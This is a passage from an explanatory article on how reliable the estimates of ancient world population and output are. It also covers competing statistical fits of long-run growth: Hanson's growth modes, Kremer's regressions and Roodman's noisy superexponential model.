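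The method gives some odd results. De Long's lowest estimate of average income in a million years is $331, in 1300, because world population was about to shrink. This makes people in 1300 poorer than the hominids of a million years earlier. Historians generally think that incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death of the 1340s, since fewer people shared the same land.

De Long also multiplied growth in income since 1800 by four, to allow for goods that earlier people could not buy at any price. His preferred series, which Hanson used, includes this "somewhat arbitrary" adjustment. Newberry and Roodman omit it, and Roodman pointed out that new goods had appeared before 1800 too.

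Newberry and Roodman disagree about the rest of De Long's work. Newberry considers De Long's series without the new-goods adjustment the most accurate available, mainly because the Maddison Project cannot produce a world total. Roodman rejects it because it applies a relationship from the century in which the world escaped Malthusian conditions to the millennia before that escape. Roodman also compared De Long's results with the figures Maddison later published. De Long has income rising from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000 and then barely changing, whereas Maddison has it falling slightly and then rising by a quarter. Maddison's figures aren't measurements either, so this disagreement doesn't show that De Long is wrong.

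The choice affects how much growth appears to accelerate. In Roodman's series, the growth rate of output rises fourfold between the first millennium and the five centuries after it. In De Long's series, again without the new-goods adjustment, the rate rises only from 0.06% to 0.10% a year, although the two series use nearly the same population figures.

### Figures that come from a theory

When researchers use a theory of growth to fill gaps in the data, later researchers cannot use those estimates to test the theory. De Long calculated income per person before 1820 from population with a formula, so his income figures add no information beyond population. Whenever population growth speeds up, the formula raises income per person, so output growth speeds up even more than population growth. If someone fits a growth model to this output series and finds the Malthusian pattern, the pattern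 comes from De Long's assumption.

Roodman's own series has a milder version of the problem. He set everyone's income at $400 a year up to 10,000 BCE and used Maddison's figures for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. For dates in between, he assumed that the logarithm of income changed in proportion to the logarithm of population. This follows the long-run association between the two but gets the short run wrong. In the series, income falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 because population fell. Roodman acknowledged this and tested how much using De Long's figures instead changed the fitted model.

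The most consequential case is world population in the year 1, which McEvedy and Jones put at 170 million. Durand had quoted five other estimates, which averaged nearly 300 million, and McEvedy and Jones conceded that theirs fell outside the range Durand thought defensible. They based their figure on their study of the Roman world, and they may be right about that. But they also argued that, since nearly everyone accepted about 265 million for the year 1000, a lower start would fit better on the rising curve that "everyone agrees best describes mankind's population growth". They called their figure the null hypothesis, which others would have to argue against. They suspected Deevey of having read an even lower figure, 133 million, off a graph.

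The case for 170 million rested partly on the assumption that growth should have been rising, so a series that includes that figure is not independent evidence of rising growth.

The bias can also favor a phase transition. If a researcher assumes that income stayed at subsistence until 1500, the graph will be flat until 1500 and bend afterwards, as it would in a phase transition. The table below sorts the standard figures by how much they rely on observation.

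| Figures | Main source | How they arose |
|---|---|---|
| Population, 1 million to 25,000 BCE | Deevey | Guess: assumed area times assumed density |
| Population, 10,000 BCE | McEvedy and Jones | Guess: habitable area times a density inferred from apes and recent hunters |
| Population, 5000 to 500 BCE | McEvedy and Jones | Guess: round growth figures for each millennium |
| Population, 1 to 1700 | McEvedy and Jones | Country estimates from a few surviving counts and many analogies |
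| Population, 1750 to 1900 | McEvedy and Jones | A growing share of census counts |
| Population since 1920 | United Nations | Mostly census counts |
| Income in 1, 1000 and 1500 | Maddison | Judgement, with better records for a few countries |
| Income at other dates before 1500 | De Long, Roodman | Interpolation from population, using a theory |
| Income since 1820 | Maddison | Estimates from economic statistics |

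The analogies in the fourth row can be fairly bold. Population doubled between 1000 and 1300 in most European countries with records, and McEvedy and Jones took this as strong evidence that it had doubled in those without. They wrote that they had not just pulled their prehistoric and ancient figures out of the sky, then added, "Well, not often."

### How large the errors could be

The History Database of the Global Environment (HYDE), which the geographer Kees Klein Goldewijk maintains at Utrecht University for use in climate models, is one of the few sources to put ranges on its figures. Klein Goldewijk and colleagues gave these in 2017, and Roodman used them to give less weight to older data:

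| Date | HYDE's range for world population |
|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | ±100% |
| 1 CE | ±75% |
| 1700 | ±25% |
| 1900 | ±5% |
| 2000 | ±1% |

HYDE's developers attach no probabilities to these ranges, and a range of ±100% nominally includes a population of zero. The ranges are rough grades of confidence, but they give an idea of how uncertain the estimates are. Applied to McEvedy and Jones's figures, they put population between 43 and 298 million in the year 1 and between 458 and 763 million in 1700. Growth between those dates could then have been anything from 1.5-fold to 18-fold, and the doubling time anything from 400 to 2,700 years. The extremes are unlikely, but possibilities ranging from no acceleration to a great deal of it lie well inside them.

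Newer releases have not narrowed the range much. When releasing version 3.2, Klein Goldewijk (2017) wrote that many uncertainties remained and that better knowledge of antiquity would require work across disciplines. Utrecht University lists a 2023 version that added lower and upper scenarios to the baseline. Version 3.5 followed in June 2025 (Klein Goldewijk, 2025, *HYDE data for the Global Carbon Budget (2025)*). According to the Dutch Colonial Environmental History Network, it uses radiocarbon dates for the start of farming in Eurasia and ArchaeoGlobe, a survey of archaeologists' judgements, for the rest of the world. These additions help to show when farming reached each place, but not how many people lived there in the year 1.

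Newberry judged that HYDE's population figures, at least up to version 3.2, were essentially those of McEvedy and Jones with better modern data. Roodman found no sign that HYDE added new information about early periods. He declined to use its population figures because it fills in values at regular intervals between the original estimates, and those values would count as further observations in a statistical model.

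### What the figure for the year 1 decides

In the exchange with Garfinkel, Christiano worked out how much depends on this one number. Suppose that the economy grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, which is roughly what De Long's tables show. If it had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years, the total growth over those years would have been

5^(10,000 ÷ 1,700) ≈ 13,000-fold

If income hardly changed, a world of 170 million people in the year 1 would have started with about 13,000 people in 10,000 BCE. Estimates for that date are poor, but nobody thinks they are that poor, so growth must have been much faster after the year 1 than before it. Now suppose that the figure for the year 1 is too low and that the economy only doubled between then and 1500. The same calculation gives

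2^(10,000 ÷ 1,500) ≈ 100-fold

This implies roughly two million people in 10,000 BCE. That is within the range of one to ten million in the U.S. Census Bureau's table of published estimates, so growth need not have sped up at all in this case.

Part of the gap between 13,000 and 100 comes from the different end dates, since population grew fast in the sixteenth century. McEvedy and Jones's own figures up to 1500 are a fairer test. In those figures, population grows 2.5-fold between the years 1 and 1500. At that rate, it would have grown 450-fold over the previous 10,000 years. Their figures for those years show 42-fold growth, so there is still an acceleration, but a smaller one.

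It disappears with other population estimates. The Census Bureau's table lists estimates for the year 1 that range from 170 to 400 million. The comparison below uses three sources that cover both the year 1 and 1500, and starts each from 4 million people in 10,000 BCE.

| Source | Population in 1 CE | Population in 1500 | Doubling time, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Doubling time, 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
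| McEvedy and Jones | 170 million | 425 million | 1,850 years | 1,130 years |
| Biraben | 255 million | 460 million | 1,670 years | 1,760 years |
| United Nations, 1999 | 300 million | 500 million | 1,610 years | 2,040 years |

Population growth speeds up in the first row, stays about the same in the second and slows down in the third. If we keep McEvedy and Jones's figures for the other two dates, growth sped up only if the population in the year 1 was below about 230 million. Adding income raises that threshold. On Roodman's output series, with income in the year 1 held at $467, it is almost exactly 300 million, which McEvedy and Jones called the orthodox figure.

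The starting date matters as much. McEvedy and Jones estimate that population rose only from 4 to 5 million between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. If we start in 5000 BCE, their population doubles every 980 years up to the year 1 and every 1,130 years from then until 1500. So even with the low figure for the year 1, growth does not accelerate. Christiano would count the slow early stretch as part of a long speed-up. On the phase-transition account, farming was still replacing hunting during that stretch, so those millennia belong to the earlier transition and are little evidence of whether farming economies accelerated.

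Christiano agreed that the output figure for the year 1 could easily be off by a factor of two or more, which is enough to prevent any inference about growth rates in the periods before and after it. In his view, discarding the period also removes some evidence against continuous acceleration, because even the standard figures show slower growth between the year 1 and 1500 than that model predicts. The remaining evidence is the undisputed acceleration across all of history and the rise in growth after 1500, which the two sides explain differently.

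McEvedy and Jones describe three cycles of population growth in their figures, rather than a steady rate or a steady acceleration. The first began with farming, grew fastest between 1000 and 500 BCE, at 0.14% a year, and stalled around 200 CE, when the Roman and Chinese empires were both running into limits. In the medieval cycle, growth peaked at 0.19% a year in the eleventh century, and population peaked at 360 million around 1200, before the Mongol invasions and the plague. The modern cycle began in the fifteenth century. Its growth had already reached 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century and went far higher after 1700.

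Even before 1700, population growth looks like acceleration with large shocks, but the rates being compared cover periods of different lengths. The rate for the first cycle is an average over 500 years, while those for the eleventh and sixteenth centuries are averages over 100, and averages over shorter periods tend to be more extreme. Over the 500 years from 1000 to 1500, population grew by only 0.09% a year, more slowly than in the first cycle. The dates in the standard series get closer together toward the present, so its recent growth spurts will tend to look sharper than its ancient ones.

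### Counting radiocarbon dates

Because the written record is thin, archaeologists have tried to estimate population from what people left in the ground. Living things take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, until they die. Half of what remains then decays about every 5,700 years, so the share left in a piece of charcoal, bone or seed indicates its age. The amount of carbon-14 in the air has varied, so laboratories convert each reading with a calibration curve, which gives a range of calendar years with a probability for each.

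To make a population curve, researchers collect hundreds or thousands of dated samples from one region and add together their spreads of possible dates. A sample that is equally likely to come from either of two centuries adds half a sample to each. If the summed curve is twice as high in 3000 BCE as in 4000 BCE, they infer that about twice as many people were living there. The method gives only relative population levels, and researchers need to correct for archaeologists taking many samples at a few famous sites.

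Garfinkel examined graphs and summary figures from published population curves for several regions. Most of the curves show a huge spurt of growth within a few thousand years, which the archaeologists often attributed to the beginning of intensive farming. In many, population then levelled off or fell. Growth over the millennia containing a spurt averaged about the same as the standard estimate for the world between the years 1 and 1500. If this is right, medieval farming populations grew no faster than those of thousands of years earlier. Garfinkel regarded these as the best-grounded data available and as weak evidence against hyperbolic growth. Roodman called the collection a favourite part of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and took it to suggest that farming, like industry, had brought distinct accelerations in different regions.

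Christiano was much less impressed, because anyone can split a noisy curve at the most convenient date and fit a steady rate to each side, and that date differed from region to region. He had fitted curves to simulated economies that accelerated continuously with random shocks, and individual runs looked much like the archaeological graphs. Garfinkel replied that the date was meaningful because it marked the start of intensive farming in each region. Christiano then asked whether archaeologists could identify intensive farming independently of the rise in population, since several regions had farmed for a long time before their spurt. Garfinkel was not sure they could.

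The curves also have biases of their own:

- **Loss of old material.** Bones rot and rivers wash sites away, so fewer samples survive from earlier periods. Suppose that population never changes, and that buried material loses 30% of its remaining bulk in its first thousand years, 20% in the second and 10% in the third. The surviving samples would suggest growth of 11%, then 25%, then 43% per millennium. Decay alone would have produced an accelerating population. Researchers correct for this, but the correction assumes a rate of loss.
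- **Calibration.** Between about 800 and 400 BCE the calibration curve is nearly flat, so samples from four different centuries give almost the same reading. Peaks and troughs near such stretches may reflect the curve and not the people.
- **Changing ways of life.** Farmers dig storage pits, build houses and burn fuel in one place for years, whereas hunters leave scattered camps. A region that took up farming would produce more datable material even if its population stayed the same. This bias is largest just when the spurts occur, and it was Christiano's main reason for distrusting them.
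- **Missing declines.** Birchenall notes that archaeological methods find explosions more readily than crashes.

The method is weakest around the year 1, when a reliable figure matters most. Archaeologists have less reason to pay for radiocarbon dates where coins, inscriptions and well-dated pottery survive, so the summed curves become unreliable for much of Eurasia after about 500 BCE. Newberry concludes that the archaeological record can support estimates for particular places and times but is too patchy for a world total over many millennia.

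Later work has made the data easier to use but has not settled these problems. *Increased Holocene diversity in Europe linked to human-associated vegetation change* draws on datasets that Bird and colleagues published in 2022, and compares a pollen index of human influence with both radiocarbon curves and HYDE's population figures. Using several proxies is better than trusting one, although newer versions of HYDE include radiocarbon dates and so are no longer fully independent of the radiocarbon curves. Garfinkel's reading of the graphs was informal, and in 2020 he expected a far more rigorous analysis that Alex Lintz was working on to supersede it.

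### What genes can and cannot show

Geneticists can also estimate past population sizes from genetic differences between living people. A large population accumulates more random mutations, and a population that shrinks loses some of its variety. These estimates give the effective population size, which can be far smaller than the actual number of people because it is the size of an idealised population, with random mating and constant numbers, that would have the same diversity.

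One reason is that small generations affect effective size much more than large ones do. When population varies, the effective size is roughly the harmonic mean of the generations' populations, which is the number of generations divided by the sum of 1 ÷ population for each generation. A group with 100,000 members for nine generations and 1,000 for one has an average size of 90,100 but an effective size of about 9,200. Geneticists commonly put the long-run effective size of the human population at around 10,000, whereas McEvedy and Jones estimated 1.7 million individuals even for *Homo erectus*.

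Hanson's population figure for two million years ago is 20,000, which comes from genetic evidence of a bottleneck. Roodman points out that this describes the breeding group from which people today descend, and that other groups may have been alive at the time. Hanson's next figure, half a million people between one million and 500,000 years ago, comes from a 1984 paper by the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss. Weiss multiplied 34.5 million square kilometres by 0.28 people per square kilometre, which gives about 9.7 million, not 0.5 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily supposed that the paper contained a mistake. Roodman went back to Deevey's figures because nobody had clearly improved on them.

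Genetic diversity reflects how long a population has existed as well as its size. African populations are the most diverse. Birchenall argues that Africa had more people than Eurasia before farming, but concedes that current methods can't separate the effects of size and age.

Genetic data may still show changes in growth. Newberry cites a 2011 study by Gignoux, Henn and Mountain, who found that population growth was five times as fast after the invention of farming as in earlier expansions of hunter-gatherers. The finding supports a real speed-up at the start of farming, but it may overstate the change in total numbers, because farming families who displaced their hunting neighbours would leave the same genetic trace as those who settled empty land. The years 1 to 1500 span only fifty or sixty generations, too few for genetic evidence to replace the missing census.

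## World output fitted as a few growth modes

Testing the phase-transition account against the long series requires a quantitative formula. Several authors had drawn exponential curves beside graphs of world population, but Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, seems to have been the first to fit a sequence of exponentials to world output.

### A plain sum of exponentials

The data are 54 estimates of world output from 2 million BCE to 2000 CE, measured by the number of people that output could support at subsistence. There is little data on the hunting regime, since the only two estimates from before 10,000 BCE are doubtful ones that Hanson substituted for De Long's.

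The simplest formula adds up modes that each grow at a constant rate:

output = c₁ × 2^(t ÷ D₁) + c₂ × 2^(t ÷ D₂) + …

t is the date, D is a mode's doubling time and c is its size at a reference date, so each mode needs two parameters. Hanson chose the values that minimized the squared differences between the logarithms of the formula and the estimates, so a 10% error in 3000 BCE counts as much as a 10% error in 1990.

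Such a sum behaves like the earlier example of two sectors that don't interact. A fast mode barely affects the total while it is tiny, and the speed of its takeover depends only on the two growth rates. If farming output doubles every 860 years and industrial output every 15, industry's share goes from 10% to 90% in about a century. The rise in world growth took much longer, so a sum of three modes fits the data visibly badly. Hanson therefore added a fourth, with a doubling time of 58 years, but could not say what it stood for and suspected that it only served to slow the transition.

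### Letting the sharpness vary

Hanson's preferred version drops the unexplained mode and combines the others with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, which economists normally use for inputs that can partly replace each other. Two modes of size x and y combine like this:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a = 1, output is the sum of x and y. As a grows very large, output approaches the larger of the two, and the switch between modes becomes instant. If x and y are both 100, output is 133 at a = 2.4, 200 at a = 1 and 400 at a = 0.5. The modes are mostly substitutes when a is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. With complements, the old mode still affects output long after the new one has appeared.

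The growth rate of the total is still an average of the two modes' rates, but the weights are now x^a and y^a. The weight on the new mode rises from 10% to 90% in about 4.4 ÷ (a × the difference between the two growth rates) years. Putting in Hanson's estimates gives:

| Transition | Fitted a | Years from 10% to 90% | Years if a were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting to farming | 2.4 | 2,400 | 5,800 |
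| Farming to industry | 0.094 | 430 | 40 |

Hanson attributes the difference to competition for resources. Hunters and farmers wanted the same land and labour, so one way of life displaced the other. Better farming, by contrast, freed workers for industry, and industry supplied farmers with better tools. A 430-year transition also passes Erdil's test, since it is less than half the doubling time of the farming economy.

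Hanson later gave up the contrast between a sharp transition and a smooth one. In his Overcoming Bias post *Testing My Growth Model*, he supposes that the move to farming was about as smooth as the move to industry, with growth speeding up gradually from around 100,000 to around 5,000 years ago. This roughly agrees with the formula, because a power of 0.094 would stretch the farming transition to about 60,000 years. But it means that even Hanson did not rely on the 2.4 in the original fit, which depends on the worst data in the series.

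### The estimates

Both versions have eight free parameters. The plain sum has two for each of its four modes, and the CES version has two for each of its three modes plus a power for each of the two transitions.

| Version | Mode | Doubling time | Year it became the largest | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings of output it added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | | 8.7 |
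| Plain sum | Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 270-fold | 7.5 |
| Plain sum | Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 15-fold | 3.2 |
| Plain sum | Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 4-fold | over 6.3 |
| CES | Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | | 8.9 |
| CES | Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 250-fold | 7.6 |
| CES | Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 140-fold | over 9.2 |

The last column compares output at the end of a mode with what the earlier modes alone would have produced, so in the CES version industry can have added nine doublings by 2000 even though it doesn't become the largest mode until 2020. Hanson also lists a possible mode before hunting, the brain size of the largest-brained animals, which doubled about every 34 million years for 550 million years. He admits that brain size isn't obviously output.

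The paper is known for finding that output grew a few hundredfold in each mode and that each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the last. That pattern holds only in the CES version. In the plain sum, each mode is faster than the last by a factor of 270, 15 and then 4.

### How good is the fit?

Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% for the plain sum and 1.7% for the CES version, whose total squared error is 8.5% smaller. A hyperbolic curve, the only smooth acceleration in the comparison, has an average error of 10%.

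These percentages probably refer to the logarithm of output rather than output itself. A farming curve with an 860-year doubling time rises by half between 1000 and 500 BCE, while estimated population doubles. It rises 2.2-fold between the years 1 and 1000, while De Long's output estimates rise 1.9-fold. The curve must therefore often miss by around 10% in the early part of the series. Hanson notes that the main errors are unexplained waves lasting 500 to 1,500 years. In the December 2000 version of his paper, the average error is smaller than the average uncertainty in the estimates, so a gap of a tenth of a percentage point gives no real reason to prefer either version.

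The large gap between 1.8% and 10% is only weak evidence against noisy acceleration. A hyperbolic curve has at most three parameters, while the growth-mode fit has eight. It also doesn't allow for shocks, so a single bad millennium pushes every later estimate off the curve. The best-fitting hyperbola reaches infinity in 2004, which with a scale effect of 1 means growth of 25% a year in 2000. The comparison is evidence against a smooth hyperbola, which Christiano and Roodman don't believe in either.

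In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman complains more generally that Hanson, like most writers on the subject, never addresses quality of fit systematically. Without a stated probability for errors of each size, any curve can be said to fit the data, because any gap between them can be counted as error. Using squared errors also treats the 54 estimates as independent evidence, although most of the early ones are based on McEvedy and Jones.

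Hanson tested both versions by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century. The plain sum forecast a 35-fold rise in output and the CES version a 22-fold rise, while the actual rise in the series was 37-fold. On Roodman's figures it was a little under twentyfold, and De Long's adjustment for new goods accounts for most of the difference. The CES version did worse because it dated the arrival of industry to 2060 instead of 2020, although its doubling time for industry changed only from 6.4 to 6.3 years. Hanson concluded that the growth rates were more reliable than the dates.

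The plain sum and the CES version fit almost equally well, but industrial output doubles every 15 years in the plain sum and every 6.3 in the CES version. Data from 2000 to 2019 fit the slower rate better. Output should have grown 2.4-fold over that period under the plain sum's estimates and 2.7-fold under the CES estimates. Roodman reports that it doubled, or grew about 2.3-fold if De Long's adjustment continues at its earlier pace.

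### Why industry comes out at 12% a year

A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of nearly 12% a year, and no frontier economy has sustained anything close to that. Even in the United States, long-run growth per person combined with the rapid population growth of the 1820s would come to less than 5% a year.

The CES version never says that the world has grown at 12%. In that version the industrial takeoff is still under way, and the growth rate at any date is a mixture of the farming and industrial rates:

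| Year | Weight on industry | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 1% | 0.2% | 310 years |
| 1700 | 4% | 0.5% | 150 years |
| 1800 | 9% | 1.1% | 62 years |
| 1900 | 23% | 2.6% | 27 years |
| 1950 | 33% | 3.7% | 19 years |
| 2000 | 45% | 5.1% | 14 years |
| 2100 | 69% | 8.0% | 9 years |
| Eventually | 100% | 11.6% | 6.3 years |

World growth climbed from about 1700 until about 1960. With only one new mode, the formula can fit so long a climb only as the first half of a slow transition to much faster growth. De Long's adjustment for new goods raises the estimated growth rate further, because it multiplies output by four over two centuries, which adds about 0.7 percentage points a year.

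Erdil's explanation is that the 2020 date and the 12% are artefacts of geography. Industry began in Britain and the Netherlands, then spread to the rest of Europe and its overseas offshoots, then to Japan, and later elsewhere. Each country might have moved fairly quickly to growth of about 3% a year, apart from a period of faster growth while it caught up. World output adds these transitions together, so a formula with a single transition date fits them as one long transition.

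Christiano did not think the staggered spread of industry could explain enough of the slow rise in growth, because the rise was slow even in Britain, where industrialization started. British growth was below 1% a year when the industrial revolution began and, as Christiano recalled, did not reach 3% until the twentieth century. Erdil accepted that the transition would have been gradual even without the staggered spread, and that this could contradict a direct sum of exponentials, though not the phase-transition account in general. Christiano also objected that the CES version, like noisy acceleration, implies that growth should have kept rising after 1960, which it did not.

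Hanson looked for early signs of the industrial mode in activities that grew at the new rate before the whole economy did. The best candidate is scientific journals, whose number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. At that time, world output took about a century to double. The number of American engineers doubled every 10 years and the number of important discoveries every 20. Hanson calls this weak support for the idea that the new mode is a scientific way of spreading knowledge. The support is weak because many small things grow fast for a while, so a search for matching rates will usually find some.

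### Objections to the formula

Read literally, the formula implies that every mode existed from the beginning. Roodman points out that the growth behind each later revolution would already have been under way among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, starting from different levels. In the plain sum, farming equals hunting in 4700 BCE and halves with every 860 years further back. By 2 million BCE it has halved more than 2,300 times, and its share of the economy is a decimal with almost 700 zeros before the first nonzero digit.

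Hanson thinks old and new economies overlapped, since farming populations seem to have grown exponentially for several millennia before farming became dominant. But he also suggests a reading that doesn't require farming to have existed for two million years. A new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or people may have more chances to discover one as the economy grows. If so, the formula describes the record, but the early part of each exponential has no historical meaning. The version with random discoveries is close to Christiano's view that each doubling of output carries a fair chance of a further speed-up. Hanson and Christiano still disagree about how large and how rare the speed-ups are.

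There are also only two transitions. A critic objected that two examples don't make a law, and Erdil replied that any forecast needs some model, and that the origin of life and the burst of new animal forms in the Cambrian period look like abrupt changes too, although we know very little about them. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky sees no strong reason for growth modes to follow a pattern in their timing or speed, but considers Hanson's extrapolation to a still faster mode a reasonable best guess if they do. The small number also matters for explaining the past, because two transitions, each with its own speed-up and power, leave almost nothing to test the general idea against. Christiano tried fitting mixtures of exponentials to separate populations and found that each population needed completely different parameters.

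Garfinkel denies that transitions need to look like sums of exponentials. Growth could have been irregular before the change and followed any path during it. The failures of Hanson's formula therefore don't count against the phase-transition account, but the formula's successes also give the account little support.

### Erdil's alternative

Erdil thought Hanson's general approach was sound and the specification poor. The five-parameter sketch mentioned earlier would replace a curve fitted to one history with a recipe for generating many:

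1. Draw the number of doublings a regime lasts from an exponential distribution, which has one parameter, its average. With an average of eight doublings, about 12% of regimes would end within a single doubling.
2. Draw the speed-up of the next regime from a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This takes two parameters, for the centre and the spread.
3. Draw each year's growth from another lognormal distribution. The regime fixes the average, and one parameter sets the ratio of the average to the scatter.
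4. Use one more parameter for how smoothly one regime turns into the next.

Each year's shock would have a lasting effect on the level of output, so the model could produce long waves like those that must be counted as errors under Hanson's formula. The dates and growth rates of the actual regimes would be random draws instead of parameters, but anyone fitting the model would still need to infer them from the data. The two speed-up parameters would have to be estimated from just two observed speed-ups.

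The third step needs to be changed so that the scatter has its own value in each regime, which adds parameters. A scatter equal to the average is plausible for industrial growth of 3% a year. In a farming regime growing at 0.08% a year, it would imply growth of about 8% over a century, give or take 0.8%, and a century of decline would be practically impossible. But world population fell in the fourteenth century. For such a fall to be unremarkable, the yearly scatter would have to be about ten times the average, and the same ratio would make industrial growth swing by 30 percentage points from year to year.

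Erdil said designing a good model of this kind was a challenge and planned to return to it. Nobody seems to have published a fit of the sketch since, so anyone who wants to test the phase-transition account on world data still has to start from Hanson's formula.

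## World output fitted as one noisy accelerating process

The noisy-acceleration account needs fewer parameters than Hanson's formula. If the growth rate depends on the size of population or output, a researcher can calculate it for each interval in a long series and estimate how quickly it rises with size. In 1993 Kremer did this for population, and in 2020 Roodman did it for output with a model that lets shocks affect later growth.

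### Kremer's regressions

Kremer used 37 intervals between 1 million BCE and 1990. The simplest version draws a straight line through the growth rates:

growth rate (% a year) = constant + 0.52 × population (billions)

On this line, a world of one billion people grows at about 0.5% a year and a world of three billion at about 1.6%. The constant is almost exactly zero, as it should be if the growth rate is proportional to population, and the line accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates. But this result depends mostly on the most recent intervals, which have the fastest growth. When Kremer gave longer intervals more weight, the slope barely changed, but the line accounted for only 62% of the variation.

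To estimate B, Kremer replaced population with population to the power B and let the data choose the power:

| Last interval begins | Longer intervals count more | B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Yes | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| 1960 | Yes | 1.22 | 0.11 |
| 1980 | No | 1.43 | 0.12 |
| 1960 | No | 0.91 | 0.10 |

The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance alone, and the true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate. Changing the weights or dropping two decades moves B by more than that. Kremer advised readers to take these estimates "with a grain of salt", because quite different values fit the data almost as well.

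Kremer also tested for a structural break in 1800. He found none using all the data, but could find one when he left out the last two intervals. He thought people might well have become more inventive around then, either for social reasons or because a group of related inventions came within reach together. This explanation is close to the phase-transition account, though people usually cite the paper against that account.

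The errors in Kremer's regressions are also correlated from one interval to the next. The Durbin–Watson statistic is 2 when successive errors are uncorrelated and falls towards 0 as they become more alike. It is about 0.9 in the weighted regressions for B, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55 between successive errors. Kremer suspected a break around 200 BCE because the statistic rises to 1.73 when the regression uses only data from 200 BCE to 1960.

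### Stopping the data before industry

Garfinkel pointed out that this kind of regression would give a B clearly above zero even if growth were zero until 1700 and a steady 2% afterwards. For *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel therefore reran the regression on population figures starting in 10,000 BCE, adding one date at a time to see when acceleration became visible.

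With data up to 1700, B lay between about −0.2 and 0.5. Population grew roughly 150-fold over that period, so its growth rate would have fallen by almost two thirds at the low end of the range and risen twelvefold at the high end. B was clearly below 1, but it was not clearly above zero until the data reached about 1750.

The result changes if longer intervals get more weight. B is then clearly above zero for most end dates, mainly because of one interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BCE. That interval covers 5,000 of the 11,700 years before 1700, so it gets more than 40% of the weight. Population also grew far more slowly during it than over the following 6,700 years. When Garfinkel left it out, B was again not clearly above zero until the end date reached about the Industrial Revolution. A positive B that depends on that interval may only reflect the start of farming.

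Kremer reported that with weighting, population was significantly related to growth at every end date after 4000 BCE. The starting point probably explains much of the difference, because Kremer's series goes back a million years and so includes the speed-up from hunting to farming, which neither side disputes.

Garfinkel's wide range is not evidence of steady exponential growth either, because, as Kremer pointed out, random mistakes in the population figures tend to hide acceleration. If the figure for one date is too low, measured growth from that date is too high, which makes small populations appear to grow fast. Garfinkel put little weight on the regression in either direction because so many of the figures are close to guesses.

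Christiano thought that regressing growth rates on population was the wrong approach because it is very sensitive to noise, and preferred to compare average growth over widely separated dates. Garfinkel replied that one fast stretch could also be noise, so a statistical test was needed. Another commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* traced part of the disagreement to how much weight each period of history should get. Every year should count equally if speed-ups tend to come once every so many years, but recent centuries should count for far more if they tend to come once every so many doublings of output. In Roodman's series, output doubled about eight times in the 11,700 years before 1700 and about seven and a half times in the 319 years after it.

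### Whether B has to be 1

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B was 1, when the question was whether it was above zero. Garfinkel accepted this and proposed a new test, that with accurate data from 5000 BCE to 1700 and a sensible treatment of noise, the estimate of B should not be significantly below 0.5. A range that ends at about 0.5 is borderline on that test, and it also contains zero. The preindustrial data therefore count against Kremer's value of 1 but provide little evidence on whether growth accelerated more gently.

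Roodman also disagreed that only the early data matter. He argued that economists studying modern growth developed the theory that more people produce more ideas, so modern data test it too. He added that Garfinkel ignored the fitting errors in his example of growth that jumps from zero to 2%. A superexponential curve fitted to that history would underestimate growth just after the jump and overestimate it later. The errors would be a run of positives followed by a run of negatives, and someone who checked them could reject the curve.

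That check only works if the model specifies how large and how independent its errors should be. In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman credited Kremer with the only earlier work that did this properly, but thought its treatment of errors was inconsistent.

### Why shocks have to feed through

Kremer's method adds a separate error to the formula's predicted growth rate for each interval. If this is right for five-year periods, then over ten years a positive error in the first half raises output and so speeds up growth in the second half. A regression on intervals of mixed lengths misses this effect, because it applies the same formula to the whole ten years with a single error.

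The difference grows with time. Suppose output starts at 100 and grows by 20% in the first century, the growth rate rises in proportion to output, and luck raises or lowers that rate by 10 percentage points each century.

| | After 1 century | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good luck every time | 130 | 177 | 257 | 415 |
| No luck either way | 120 | 149 | 193 | 268 |
| Bad luck every time | 110 | 123 | 141 | 167 |

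After four centuries, good luck has added 147, while bad luck has taken away only 101. Large positive surprises are therefore more common in a superexponential economy than symmetrical errors would suggest, and a regression that assumes symmetrical errors will tend to overstate how strongly a lucky run supports a break.

### Roodman's equation

Roodman avoids the inconsistency by letting shocks arrive at every moment. The model is a diffusion, a kind of equation that physicists use for drifting particles and financial economists use for share prices:

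change in Y = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) × dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) × dW

Y is world output in billions of 1990 dollars, and dt is a very short time step. The s term is the part of output that people reinvest in producing more. Divided by Y, it becomes s × Y^B, the superexponential formula from the start of this article. The δ (delta) term is a steady gain or loss, such as people forgetting knowledge. The last term is random. At each step, dW is a fresh draw from a bell curve centred on zero, and σ (sigma) sets the size of its effect.

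The model has only one variable, although Roodman's theory of growth has several. As such a system approaches infinity, each variable comes to follow its own superexponential curve with a shared exponent, so one variable can stand for the whole. When this happens depends on the starting quantities and can be found only by simulation. Roodman uses randomness partly as a substitute for this complexity, so the shocks represent everything the single variable leaves out, as well as plagues and wars.

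The random term is the least natural part of the equation, because Roodman chose its form so that the equation could be solved exactly. Replacing Y with X = Y^(−B) gives a process that the mathematician William Feller solved in 1951 and that financial economists later used to model interest rates. The solution gives the probability distribution of output at any future date. But the same B now controls both the acceleration and the size of the shocks, and Roodman warned that this could lead to wrong estimates of how random history has been.

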